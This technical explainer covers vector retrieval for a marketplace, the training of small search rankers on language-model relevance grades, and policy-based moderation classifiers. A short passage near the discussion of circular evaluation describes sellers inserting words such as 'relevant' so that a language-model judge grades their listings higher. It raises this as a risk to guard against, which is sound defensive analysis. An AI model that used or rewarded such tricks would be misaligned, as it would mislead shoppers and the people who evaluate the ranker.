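HNSW was much faster to search and could reach much higher accuracy. HNSW's inventors ran the comparison against a 2017 version of Faiss, so the speeds are out of date, but the trade-off between memory and accuracy comes from how the indexes are designed. One ordinary server can hold the graph for 100 million listings. Compact codes make much more sense when there are billions.

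### Encoding the query while the shopper waits

The marketplace can encode a listing hours before anyone searches for it, but it has to encode a query such as "hand-knitted jumper with pockets" after someone types it. At 50 milliseconds a query, a large model would need about 12 chips on average to handle 20 million searches a day, which is affordable. The delay is a bigger problem, because it would use half of a 100-millisecond limit before the search began.

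One solution is to keep the large model's listing vectors frozen and train a compact query encoder to approximate the large model's query vectors, for example by minimizing |f_small(query) − f_large(query)|².

The marketplace can also cache the vectors of popular queries, which shoppers repeat, and use the small encoder only for new ones. In recommendation, the "query" is usually a person, so a cache can cover everyone. *EGR* (2026) describes an advertising system at Snap that computes each user's query vector once a day and searches with the stored copy. In a two-week test, Snap added this search to its existing ones without raising the total number of candidates. The click rate rose by 0.23% and the conversion rate by 2.91%. LinkedIn keeps its cached vectors fresher than a daily job would by adding a weighted average of the stored vectors of the last ten people a member clicked. The weights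 are learned and depend partly on how recent each click is.

A query encoder can miss relevant documents that the same index would return for a better query vector. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) took frozen document vectors for 20 public datasets and used optimization to search for a vector for each query that ranked the right documents first. On nearly all the datasets, these optimized vectors retrieved at least 95% of the right documents. Real query encoders rarely reached 50%, even after fine-tuning. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of complex questions that often share few words with their answers, a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter encoder retrieved 98.2% of the right documents for its training queries and 24.5% for new ones.

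The ideal vectors are a generous standard because the optimizer was given the answers. The training sets were also small, and a shop with millions of logged searches can train its encoder on far more data. Still, the results suggest that a team with poor retrieval should check the query side before re-encoding the catalog. Wikum and colleagues also proved that some retrieval tasks have a small, perfect query encoder that a broad class of training methods can't find in a reasonable time. In their example, "waterproof insulated jacket" and "lightweight waterproof jacket" share most of their words but need very different results. The proof doesn't establish how common such tasks are in practice.

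### A better retriever behind the same ranker

LinkedIn tested its retriever offline by measuring how high it ranked the people members had clicked, within fixed pools of 100 candidates. An off-the-shelf encoder with 0.6 billion parameters scored 0.192, while LinkedIn's existing member embedding scored 0.288. Fine-tuning the encoder on LinkedIn's click data raised its score to 0.436, and adding members' recent clicks raised it to 0.450, 56% above the existing embedding. Vectors cut to 256 numbers still scored 0.432, so the new vectors' greater length explains little of the improvement.

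In the live test, LinkedIn replaced the embedding and left the ranker unchanged. The click rate rose by 7.5%, the share of members who kept their premium subscription rose by 2.1%, and page load time barely changed.

LinkedIn's engineers attribute the gap between 56% and 7.5% to the downstream ranker and the limits of the product, which reduce the effect of retrieval changes on what users see. If the new embedding replaces 30 of the 100 candidates but the four that the ranker scores highest are among the other 70, the page looks the same. The ranker was also trained on candidates from the old system, and the engineers think that training retrieval and ranking together might bring further gains. They did not test their explanation separately. The two percentages also measure different things, so a 56% better ranking score would not bring 56% more clicks even without a ranker in between.

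### Sets of results that no query can return

A better encoder may not be enough if one vector per item can't express what people ask for. If each listing's vector has only two numbers and is scaled to length 1, the listings are points on a circle. The two best matches for any query are next to each other on that circle. Ten listings form 45 pairs, but only ten of those pairs are neighbors, so no query can return any of the other 35 pairs as its top two.

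With longer vectors, queries can retrieve more of the possible sets of listings, but not all of them. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) cites Radon's theorem, an old result in geometry. The theorem implies that among any 258 listings with vectors of 256 numbers, there is some group that no query can score above all the rest. This alone is no cause for alarm, because the group might be a hundred unrelated objects that nobody would want together.

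Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, studied small sets, which are closer to what searchers want. They required that for every set of k documents out of n, some query score each member of the set at least 2γ higher than every other document. The gap γ leaves room for noise and rounding. The proof has three steps:

1. Take two different sets, S and T, and a document from each that is missing from the other. The query for S prefers the first document by 2γ, and the query for T prefers the second by 2γ. The vectors have length 1, so this is possible only if the two queries are at least 2γ apart.
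2. Draw a ball of radius γ around each query. The balls don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ.
3. In d dimensions, volume grows as the radius to the power d, so there is room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d balls.

There are C(n, k) sets of k documents and each needs its own ball, so:

d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

With γ = 0.1 and 100 million documents, the minimum is 16 numbers for pairs and 71 for sets of ten, both well below the marketplace's 256. For sets of 100, the formula gives 617.

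These are minimums, and the number needed in practice could be much higher. To estimate it, Weller and colleagues dropped the text encoder and trained the vectors directly on the correct answers until every pair of documents was retrievable. They recorded the largest collection that worked at each small vector length, then fitted a curve and extended it to longer vectors. By that curve, 256 numbers are enough for about 66,000 documents, 1,024 for about 4 million, and 3,072 for 107 million.

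The LIMIT dataset also turns the problem into text. It has 50,000 short descriptions of people and what they like, with 1,000 questions such as "Who likes apples?" Each question has two correct answers, and the questions cover nearly all the pairs among 46 people. The best embedding models struggled to put even 20% of the correct answers in their top 100. Even when they searched only those 46 people, they failed to find every correct answer in their top 20.

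### Is the dimension really to blame?

*On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that the geometric limit is real but doesn't explain why models fail on LIMIT. It shows that vectors of 2k + 1 numbers can return every set of k documents, so five numbers are enough for LIMIT's pairs. However, for pairs among 100 million documents, this construction guarantees a gap of only about 10⁻³⁴ between the scores of the right documents and the rest, which rounding would erase.

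Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, therefore asked how long vectors must be to achieve a large gap. The best possible gap for sets of k is about 1/(2√k), however long the vectors. They proved that the length needed to get close to it grows in proportion to k · log(n/k) for n documents. For sets of ten, going from 1 million documents to 100 million requires vectors only about 40% longer. Their result also weakens the figure of 617 for sets of 100, which assumes a gap of 0.1, because the best possible gap for such sets is about 0.05.

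The extended curve may not hold for other training losses. Weller and colleagues trained their vectors with a softmax loss, the kind LinkedIn used. When Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with the sigmoid loss, the kind Pinterest used for PinCLIP, the length needed for pairs stayed close to the minimum of five and hardly grew with the number of documents. These experiments also used free vectors, so they don't show how well an encoder will handle real text.

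LIMIT's results suggest that the encoders are the main problem. Weller and colleagues found that freely trained vectors of 12 numbers could handle the 46-person version, while real models with 64-number vectors could not. Wikum and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 2,560 numbers per vector on some of LIMIT's questions. It learned those perfectly but found only 6.8% of the answers to the held-out questions, although every person in those answers had appeared in training. The dimension limit matters when a system must be able to return every possible combination, which a marketplace rarely needs. A marketplace is more likely to have trouble with a query encoder that can't handle unfamiliar combinations.

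### Keywords, several vectors and reranking

Keyword search is the easiest method to add. BM25, a formula that scores documents by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight, came close to a perfect score on LIMIT. It can be thought of as a very long vector with one position for each word in the vocabulary. When Weller and colleagues replaced words in the documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for one of the embedding models. According to VentureBeat's *New DeepMind study reveals a hidden bottleneck in vector search*, the researchers recommend hybrid search, which combines keywords and embeddings. The marketplace could take 250 candidates from each method, so that embeddings find the "pullover" and keywords find the exact brand name.

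Storing several vectors per document keeps more detail. The model keeps one vector for each token, matches each query token with its closest document token, and adds up the scores:

s = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

A fine-tuned model of this kind found 99.8% of the held-out answers on LIMIT in Wikum and colleagues' test, but these models need more storage. At 128 one-byte numbers per token, a 60-token listing would take 7,680 bytes and the catalog 768 GB, 30 times as much as with single 8-bit vectors of 256 numbers. Scoring also takes more computation. Engineers can reduce these demands by merging similar token vectors or skipping unpromising documents. *NeoMME* (2026) cautions that the mathematical results and synthetic tests favoring several vectors don't show that using several works better on every task.

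Reranking adds a more capable model after the embedding search. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents and all 1,000 questions in a single prompt, and it answered every question correctly, while the best embedding model's top two results contained fewer than 60% of the answers. But a reranker can't recover documents that the embedding search missed, and it can be slow. *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026) reports a live test in which a language model reordered the results of a conversational property search. Clicks rose by 5.3% and scheduled visits by 4.8%, but responses took an average of 4.2 seconds longer. People choosing a home in a chat may accept that wait. The marketplace has a tenth of a second, so it would need a much smaller reranker.

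## Language-model relevance judgments as training labels for search rankers

A language model that takes four seconds to reorder a page of results can still improve a search that must respond in a tenth of a second if it grades results in advance. A marketplace can have a large teacher model grade a few million query–listing pairs offline, then train a small student ranker to give similar grades on its own.

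### From search logs to a trained student

The procedure has five steps:

1. Sample query–listing pairs, mostly from the search logs. The logs hold only what the old system showed, so the sample should also include listings that never appeared for the query.
2. Give the teacher each query, the listing's text and a written grading scale.
3. Collect the grades and convert them to numbers, usually between 0 and 1.
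4. Train the student on those numbers, using only the inputs it will have while a shopper waits.
5. Test the student on pairs that people have graded and that neither model saw in training.

At 50 milliseconds a pair, one chip would take about 42 hours to process 3 million pairs. Moderation teams follow much the same steps but use a written policy instead of the relevance scale.

The relevance scale needs careful wording. *An Efficient Long-Context Ranking Architecture With Calibrated LLM Distillation* (Jouanneau, Jouffroy and Palyart, 2025) describes a ranker for Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers. The teacher model's prompt defines six scores, including 0.0 for a freelancer with no relevant skills, 0.6 for one who could do the job after some time to get up to speed, and 1.0 for an expert whose skills fully match. Each prompt contains one project and twelve freelancers, with at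 least one unsuitable and one perfect match, so that the teacher can compare candidates from both ends of the scale.

Grading in groups is also cheaper. In *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?*, Yu, Bi and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-32B, a general-purpose model, grade 2.6 million query–document pairs from Chinese search logs. Grading one pair at a time took 52 hours on eight GPUs, while grading each query's results together, up to ten at once, took 7.6 hours. At their quoted price of $0.80 per GPU-hour, this cut the cost from about $333 to $49. The group grades also agreed better with human judges' grades.

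A general-purpose model with a good prompt may still produce poor training labels. In *Scaling Search Relevance*, Apple's engineers compared language models' relevance judgments for App Store searches with human labels. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds. A model with 30 billion parameters scored 0.38, while one a tenth of that size scored 0.80 after Apple fine-tuned it on earlier human judgments. Much of what a ranker learns from the fine-tuned model's labels is therefore the human judges' standard, applied to millions of new pairs.

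### Two losses worked on one pair

Suppose a shopper searches for "hand-knitted wool jumper". The teacher grades listing i, which fits the description, 0.8 and listing j, a machine-knitted acrylic jumper, 0.4. The untrained student ranks them in the wrong order, with raw scores of s_i = 0.2 and s_j = 1.0. The function σ from the logistic head turns these into p_i = 0.55 and p_j = 0.73.

The soft-label loss is the log loss that engineers use for clicks, with the teacher's grade t in place of the click's 0 or 1:

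L_soft = −[t log p + (1 − t) log(1 − p)]

This gives 0.64 for listing i and 0.91 for listing j. The lowest possible values are 0.50 and 0.67, which the student reaches when p equals t. Some teams instead use the squared difference (t − p)², which is also lowest when p equals t.

RankNet compares two listings and uses only their order. If the teacher places i above j, the loss is:

L_pair = log(1 + exp(s_j − s_i))

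Here the loss is log(1 + exp(0.8)) = 1.17. If training swapped the two scores, the loss would fall to log(1 + exp(−0.8)) = 0.37. The gradients on the two scores are equal in size and opposite in sign, so each training step raises s_i and lowers s_j. Ten listings with no ties yield 45 such pairs. *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* (Burges, 2010) traces two widely used successors back to RankNet.

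The sign is easy to get wrong. The *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview* gives the loss as log(1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))) for pairs in which i has the higher label, the same as the formula above. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives log(1 + exp(s_i − s_j)) for pairs with r_i < r_j, where r is the teacher's ranking. That is correct if a larger r means a more relevant document, but if r is a position in the list, with 1 at the top, it would train the student to reverse the teacher's ranking.

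### What clicks miss and what they record

A shopper can click only on a listing that she sees. The usual model of this is:

P(click) = P(relevant) × P(seen)

Suppose 90% of shoppers look at the first result and 20% look at the tenth. If two equally good listings hold those positions, and 10% of the people who see each one click on it, their click rates will be 9% and 2%. A ranker trained on raw clicks would learn to keep the first listing first. Engineers can correct for this by dividing each click by the estimated chance that the shopper saw the listing, but this chance is hard to estimate because a good search engine puts relevant results where people look. Yu and colleagues found that correcting for position alone brought no improvement on real logs.

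A language-model teacher can grade a listing that no shopper has seen, and it can score a partial match 0.4 where a click log would show only that no one clicked. It also gives a listing no extra credit for ranking high in an old ranker's results, though a model that grades many documents in one prompt can give less weight to those in the middle.

The logs contain information that isn't available to the teacher from the text. A £400 jumper may match the query perfectly and still not sell. The text includes the price, but not how much this marketplace's shoppers are willing to pay, that they have lost interest in mustard yellow, or that a television series made fishermen's jumpers popular last week. Clicks and purchases reflect such changes within days, while the teacher's training data stops at a fixed date.

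Yu and colleagues compared the two kinds of label directly. They trained the same ranker on clicks or on Qwen's grades, using about 260,000 queries from the logs of each of two Chinese search engines, Sogou and Baidu. They tested it on queries whose results people had graded from 0 to 4. The measure was nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1, compares a ranking with the ideal order, and penalizes mistakes near the top most. These are the scores for the top ten results:

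| Logs and training labels | All queries | Frequent | Middling | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sogou, clicks | 0.868 | 0.947 | 0.859 | 0.847 |
| Sogou, model grades | 0.882 | 0.945 | 0.889 | 0.853 |
| Sogou, both | 0.890 | 0.953 | 0.892 | 0.865 |
| Baidu, clicks | 0.606 | 0.627 | 0.638 | 0.571 |
| Baidu, model grades | 0.631 | 0.620 | 0.654 | 0.621 |
| Baidu, both | 0.633 | 0.628 | 0.659 | 0.620 |

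Training on model grades gave better results overall and on less common queries, where clicks are sparse, but clicks were better for frequent queries. On Sogou, the gap on frequent queries looks tiny, but the scores for the first result alone were 0.923 with clicks and 0.833 with model grades. Yu and colleagues explain that a popular query usually has many results on the right subject, so the order depends on each page's authority and quality, which users' clicks reflect. Giving the teacher a numerical measure of a page's authority didn't help.

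The comparison has two limitations. The teacher graded only documents already in the logs, so the study did not test how well it grades items that were never shown. The human graders judged relevance, which is closer to the teacher's task than to a shop's aim of selling things, so clicks could do better in a test based on sales.

The combined version adds the two losses, with weights that can vary with query frequency. In training, the weight on the model grades hardly varied (about 0.97 for frequent queries and 0.99 for the others), so the gain seems to come from using both kinds of label, and little of it from adjusting their weights by query frequency.

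Apple's ranker also learns from both kinds of label, and the same query–app pair can appear in its training data once with each. In a worldwide A/B test, the model-written labels raised the share of searches that led to a download by 0.24%, with the largest gains on rare queries. The share rose in 89% of the App Store's national storefronts. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern offline.

### From a reasoning model to a six-layer BERT

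Meituan, a Chinese platform for local services, uses a small BERT model to judge hundreds of millions of query–service pairs a day. *From Reasoning LLMs to BERT* (Xia, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained a teacher model and then a student.

The first stage trains the teacher, starting from the general-purpose model Qwen3-8B. The training uses 7 million examples about Meituan's queries and services, then about 34,000 pairs for which people wrote out both the reasoning and the answer. The next step is reinforcement learning, in which a separate model scores each attempt on whether the teacher understood the query, understood the service, followed the platform's rules, reasoned consistently and got the right answer.

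In the second stage, the teacher labels about 2.68 million query-service pairs from the search logs as irrelevant, moderately relevant or relevant, and writes a reason for each label. To train the student on the reasons as well as the labels, Meituan runs it on each pair twice, once with the teacher's reason attached and once without, and uses a contrastive loss to align the two vectors. When a customer searches, the student gets only the query and the service, but it has learned to produce a vector similar to the one it would produce with the reason attached.

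The team tested every model on about 12,000 pairs labeled by people. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the three labels, so the rare ones count as much as the common one:

| Model | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted with examples | 0.470 |
| Teacher after Meituan's training | 0.717 |
| Student, labels only | 0.695 |
| Student, labels and reasons | 0.708 |
| Student, labels and randomly chosen reasons | 0.692 |

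The last row is a control, which shows that the content of the reasons matters and not just the extra text. Still, the plain labels alone take the student to 97% of the teacher's score, and adding the reasons raises this only to 98.6%. These percentages compare levels of performance, so engineers use the transfer ratio to measure how much of a teacher's improvement reaches the student.

In a two-week live test, clicks on search advertisements rose by 0.91% and purchases per click by 1.06%. The control was Meituan's previous BERT of the same size, so the test does not show how much of the gain came from the new labels and how much from the use of reasons.

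### Historical labels and calibrated scores at Malt

Malt's historical labels come from freelancers who applied for projects or whom clients rejected for lacking the skills. They are sparse, and they reflect who was visible at the time. Jouanneau and colleagues trained a student on these labels and then trained the same student further on scores from Gemini 2.0 Flash. They checked both versions, and Gemini itself, against the historical labels:

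| Model | Suitable freelancers accepted | Unsuitable freelancers rejected | R-precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 91.3% | 28.7% | 0.734 |
| Student, historical labels | 98.4% | 5.8% | 0.811 |
| Student, Gemini's scores | 91.2% | 20.8% | 0.808 |

R-precision is the share of suitable people among the top R for a project, where R is the number who are suitable. The student model trained on historical labels accepted almost everyone. Gemini's scores made it stricter, but a higher cutoff would also do that, and the quality of the ranking hardly changed. This is weak evidence of a better ranker, though biased historical labels are also a poor test of whether a new ranker is free of that bias.

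The clearer benefit is calibration, which means that a score has the same meaning for every project. RankNet can't provide this, because adding 5 to all of a student's scores leaves its loss unchanged. A marketplace that wants to hide every listing below 0.4 needs more than the right order. Malt's best loss adds a term for the gap between two candidates to the squared error on each score:

L = [(t_i − t_j) − (p_i − p_j)]² + (t_i − p_i)² + (t_j − p_j)²

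For the two jumpers, the teacher's gap is 0.4 and the student's is −0.18, so the first term is 0.34. At Malt, the student's scores differed from Gemini's by an average of 0.151 without the gap term and 0.131 with it. The student scores 1,000 freelancers in 287 milliseconds when their embeddings are already stored, while a general reranker with 0.6 billion parameters took about seven minutes.

A student trained to match Gemini's scores is only as well calibrated as Gemini. The marketplace could check the student's calibration by having people judge a thousand pairs that it scored near 0.8. If people accept only 60% of them, engineers can fit a curve that maps the student's scores to human acceptance rates.

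### Labeling the ranker's likely mistakes

Most query-product pairs in a search log are easy, and the serving model already gets them right. *ADORE* (Fang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese retailer JD.com looks for the others. A fine-tuned language model labels products that the live system retrieved or displayed, and the pairs that the serving BERT model labelled differently go into BERT's training set.

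Selecting the pairs on which the ranker and teacher disagree saves training effort, but it also concentrates the teacher's errors. Suppose there are only two labels, the ranker is wrong on 10% of pairs, the teacher is wrong on 5%, and their errors are independent. They then disagree on 14% of pairs: the ranker is wrong on 9.5% and the teacher on 4.5%. The teacher is therefore wrong on about 32% of the selected pairs, compared with 5% overall, so these pairs most deserve a human check.

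JD.com's teacher tended to reject a product if the description lacked any attribute in the query, even one that didn't matter to buyers. The engineers searched the logs for products that people had bought after a query but that the teacher had called irrelevant. They used GPT-4o to write reasoning for the opposite answer, then trained the teacher to prefer it. In live tests against the existing ranker, labels from the uncorrected teacher raised clicks by 0.48% and advertising revenue by 0.23%. Labels from the corrected teacher raised them by 0.98% and 1.28%. In the search-log study, Qwen was too lenient, giving far fewer grades of 0 than people did. A team can't assume in advance whether its teacher is too strict or too lenient, and purchase logs offer an easy way to check.

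### Why the teacher can't mark the student's exam

Suppose a teacher is right on 80% of pairs. A student that copied all of its answers would score 100% against the teacher's labels, while a student that was always right would score 80%. A test on teacher labels measures agreement with the teacher, so it can't show whether a student has learned the teacher's errors or improved on them.

Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, tested what happens when the same language-model grades are used both to rank search results and to evaluate them. They took 60 search systems from TREC, a long-running series of research competitions, and graded their results with Umbrela, a tool that uses a language model to grade documents. Umbrela and human judges disagreed on which system was better in about 8% of pairs. The researchers then reranked every system's results by Umbrela's grades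 and scored them again. Human judges rated the reranked results higher, so the grades were useful for ranking, but they had become less reliable for evaluation. Disagreement rose to 18% of pairs, and twelve systems that Umbrela scored above 0.95 got only 0.68 to 0.72 from human judges. A ranker trained on a language model's grades only approximates them, so its score from that model may be less inflated, but the inflation has the same cause.

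*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) calls training on model-written labels "circularity" and notes that researchers have largely not measured how the biases of model judges combine. Sellers could easily exploit some errors. According to *Judging the Judges* (2025), adding a word such as "relevant" to a document makes a language model more likely to grade it as relevant. A ranker trained on its labels could learn to reward that trick, and a test graded by the same model would count this as a success.

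Apple, Meituan and JD.com tested their students on both human labels and live traffic. Malt's main comparison of models instead uses Gemini's scores as the correct answers. Its finding that the combined loss ranks freelancers better than squared error alone therefore shows only that the combined loss makes the student match Gemini more closely.

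## Written policies, large labeling models and small moderation classifiers

Moderation classifiers learn from labels much as search rankers do, but the standard behind the labels is a written policy, and platforms rewrite their policies often. Suppose the marketplace bans weapons but allows kitchen knives, and wants a small classifier to screen the million listings that sellers add or edit each day. Its moderation team could get from the policy to the classifier in five steps:

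1. The team writes the policy: a definition of a weapon, the kinds of listing that break the rule, the exceptions, and some borderline examples.
2. A large model receives the policy together with each of 2 million past listings and labels the listing as a violation or not.
3. People check a sample of the labels. Where they disagree with the model, they decide whether the model was wrong or the policy was unclear, and they rewrite the unclear passages.
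4. The team trains the small classifier on the labels and tests it on listings that people have labeled.
5. The small classifier scores every new listing and sends the doubtful ones to the large model or to a person.

If the marketplace later bans hunting knives too, the team edits the policy and repeats the steps from the second onward. At 50 milliseconds a listing, one chip would relabel the 2 million listings in about 28 hours. A model that writes out its reasoning might take 20 times as long, but 23 chips could then finish in about a day. People are much slower. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *FlexGuard* that annotators working from scratch labeled about 25 examples an hour. At that rate, 2 million listings would take 80,000 hours, though those annotators also graded severity, which is harder than answering a yes-or-no question about knives.

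### Editing the text instead of the labels

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier is trained on labeled examples without the policy, and has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common. To change the rule, engineers must change the examples, which here means finding the hunting knives in the old data, relabeling them and probably collecting more. A large labeling model takes the policy as an input, so the team can edit a paragraph of it and relabel the data.

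A written policy replaces only part of the labeled dataset. At TikTok, for example, large models label videos offline to produce training data for the smaller models that govern live content. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of labeler. One learns from 1 million to 5 million human-labeled videos for each rule and never receives the written guideline. The other receives the guideline with each video and needs no labels for that rule, although the team first trained it further on short videos.

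TikTok's guidelines often run to tens of thousands of words, and the model overlooked details in them. The team therefore split the guideline on sexually suggestive videos into 17 sub-items, asked the model about each one separately, and flagged the video if any answer was yes. Recall, the share of violating videos that the model caught, rose from 22.1% to 47.5%, while precision, the share of flagged videos that broke the rule, fell from 96.5% to 91.8%. This method is likely to lose some precision because every extra question adds another chance of a false alarm. If each of the 17 questions had a 1% false-alarm rate and the errors were independent, the combined rate would be 1 − 0.99¹⁷, or about 16%.

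Adding 96 example videos raised recall to 64.6%, so even this labeler needed examples as well as text. For poor-quality videos, the labeler trained on human labels had an F1 of 93.4%, against 86.1% for the best version that worked from the guideline. For sexually suggestive videos, the guideline version did better, with 76.5% against 62.2%. The best results on both came from running the trained labeler first and passing its uncertain cases to the guideline labeler. The system matched the quality of human labels and cut human labeling work by 27% for sexually suggestive videos, 52% for clickbait and 85% for inappropriate promotions.

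### A model that takes any policy

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models that anyone can download, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Each takes a policy and a piece of text, writes out its reasoning and gives a decision. OpenAI developed the approach for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding decisions that matched the judgments of human experts. The ability to apply a written policy therefore also comes partly from human labels.

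OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports results on one internal test and two public ones. The internal test gives the model several policies at once and counts a text as correct only if it applies all of them correctly. A model that applied each of five unrelated policies correctly 85% of the time would pass on only 44% of texts.

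| Model | All policies correct | 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

Training on policies raised the bigger model's score on the internal test by 13.8 points over the gpt-oss model it started from. The smaller model beat gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model, by only 0.4 points, and gpt-5-thinking did slightly better on ToxicChat, a set of questions people asked a chatbot.

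OpenAI also reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training one for more complex risks. It gives no figures, but TikTok's result on poor-quality videos is consistent with this claim. OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard when the harm is new or changing, when a team has too few examples to train a classifier, or when a good explanation matters more than speed.

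### When the small model chooses what the large one sees

Running a reasoning model on all content takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI says that safety reasoning took up to 16% of all the computing used in some recent launches. In areas such as biology and self-harm, it therefore first runs small, fast classifiers to pick out content that might be relevant, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that content.

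For the marketplace, suppose 5,000 of a day's million listings break the weapons rule. A small classifier set to catch 98% of them might pass on 60,000 listings, so the large model does 6% of the work it would otherwise do. If the large model recognizes 90% of the violations it receives, the two together catch:

0.98 × 0.90 = 88%

A perfect large model would raise this only to 98%, because 100 violations a day never reach it. The arrangement also complicates policy changes. The team can add hunting knives to the large model's policy in a minute, but the small classifier learned under the old policy and may not forward them, so it needs new labels too.

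### Teaching a small model to follow the policy

A model small enough to screen much more of the traffic could itself take the policy as input. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter language model, to take a policy and a text and output 0 or 1. The model does this in under 200 milliseconds on an Nvidia A100 chip.

A model fine-tuned on one hate-speech policy can score well by learning what hate speech usually looks like, without using the policy. Contradictory example training removes this shortcut by showing the model the same text under policies that require different answers. In the marketplace, a listing for a chef's knife would appear twice, labeled 1 under a policy that bans all blades and 0 under a policy that allows kitchenware. A model that ignored the policy would give the same answer both times, so it would get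 one of them wrong.

For each of seven kinds of harm, the team wrote a moderate policy and four variants ranging from very permissive to very strict. For some kinds, they also made three to five small edits to each version, such as removing one group from a list of protected groups. That gave about 15 to 25 policies for each of those kinds, all applied to the same texts.

The method works only if each policy has one clear answer for each text. To find unclear wording, the team used a procedure they call binocular labeling:

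1. A person drafts the policy. Claude 3 Opus rewrites it in different words with the same meaning, and people tidy the result.
2. SafetyKit, a moderation tool built on GPT-4, labels the same texts under both versions.
3. People review only the texts whose two labels differ. They correct the labels and revise the policy wherever its wording caused the split.
4. The team repeats the process until the F1 score between the two sets of labels is above 0.9.

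This saves a lot of human labeling, since most texts get the same label twice and nobody has to read them. But it is better at detecting ambiguity than error. If SafetyKit gives both versions the same wrong label, no one reviews the text.

The table gives F1 scores for CoPE and two other models. ShieldGemma, a Google safety classifier, has a fixed list of harms that excludes toxicity, which here means rudeness toward others in the conversation.

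| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | ShieldGemma-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% | 80% |
| Toxicity | 90% | 75% | – |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% | 85% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% | 78% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% | 52% |
| Hate speech, public Ethos dataset | 84% | 84% | 82% |

The first five tests used texts and policy variants that the team held back from training, but their labels came from the same process as the training labels. On Ethos, a dataset that other researchers built and labeled, CoPE only ties with GPT-4o. That is still a good result for a model that Chakrabarti and colleagues describe as about 1% of the size of the largest models. They don't know whether its weakness on harassment comes from inconsistent data or from the subject itself, and they tested CoPE only in English.

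### Moving a threshold instead of relabeling

Some policy changes only make a rule stricter or looser. Ding and colleagues handle these by scoring how harmful each text is from 0 to 100. A strict platform could block everything scoring 20 or higher, a moderate one 40 or higher, and a loose one 60 or higher, without relabeling or retraining.

An ordinary classifier's probability is a poor substitute for such a score, because training on safe and unsafe labels makes it reflect confidence that a text is unsafe rather than how harmful the text is. The team built a test of 4,000 examples with human severity grades and chose a separate threshold for each level of strictness. Even so, the F1 score of Qwen3Guard, an existing moderation model, fell by 19.2% on user prompts between the strict and loose settings. GPT-5's score, with the appropriate rules in the prompt, fell by more than 8% between its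 best and worst settings.

Training needs severity scores, which public datasets mostly lack. The team therefore had a large model score each text from a written rubric, and then corrected scores that clashed with the dataset's own safe or unsafe label:

r = a + (r′ / 100) × (b − a)

Here r′ is the large model's score, and a and b are the ends of the range allowed for that label. If unsafe texts had to score between 20 and 100, a raw score of 10 on an unsafe text would become 28. The large model also needed supervision on the test set, where its draft grades agreed with people's on 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of chatbot responses.

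If the marketplace decides to ban ivory, it needs new policy text and new labels, because no threshold on a weapons score will pick out ivory.

### A safety classifier for ordinary processors

Many companies have no spare GPUs for moderation. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers that run on a standard desktop processor and sort chatbot prompts into seven kinds of harm, or none.

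They chose the teacher by running candidate models on a benchmark. Llama Guard 3, a safety model with 8 billion parameters, had the highest macro-F1, at 0.517, and flagged the fewest harmless prompts, at 6.8%. A version with 1 billion parameters rarely used the labels for self-harm and sensitive information. The team's hardware limited them to models of at most 8 billion parameters, so they don't know whether a larger teacher would have produced a better student. Llama Guard labeled about 97,000 prompts in under eight hours.

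The benchmark's 6,361 labels come from public datasets rather than the teacher, so the scores don't just measure agreement with the teacher. The team converted the labels into its own seven categories, and nobody has compared the converted labels with human judgment. The team also added 600 harmless prompts to measure false alarms, because the other datasets contain only harmful prompts.

| Model | Macro-F1, standard prompts | Macro-F1, adversarial prompts | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Median time on a processor |
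|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 0.556 | 0.588 | 73.6% | 4.8% | – |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (student) | 0.503 | 0.568 | 70.8% | 3.8% | 128 ms |
| DistilBERT (student) | 0.500 | 0.618 | 77.1% | 10.3% | 24 ms |

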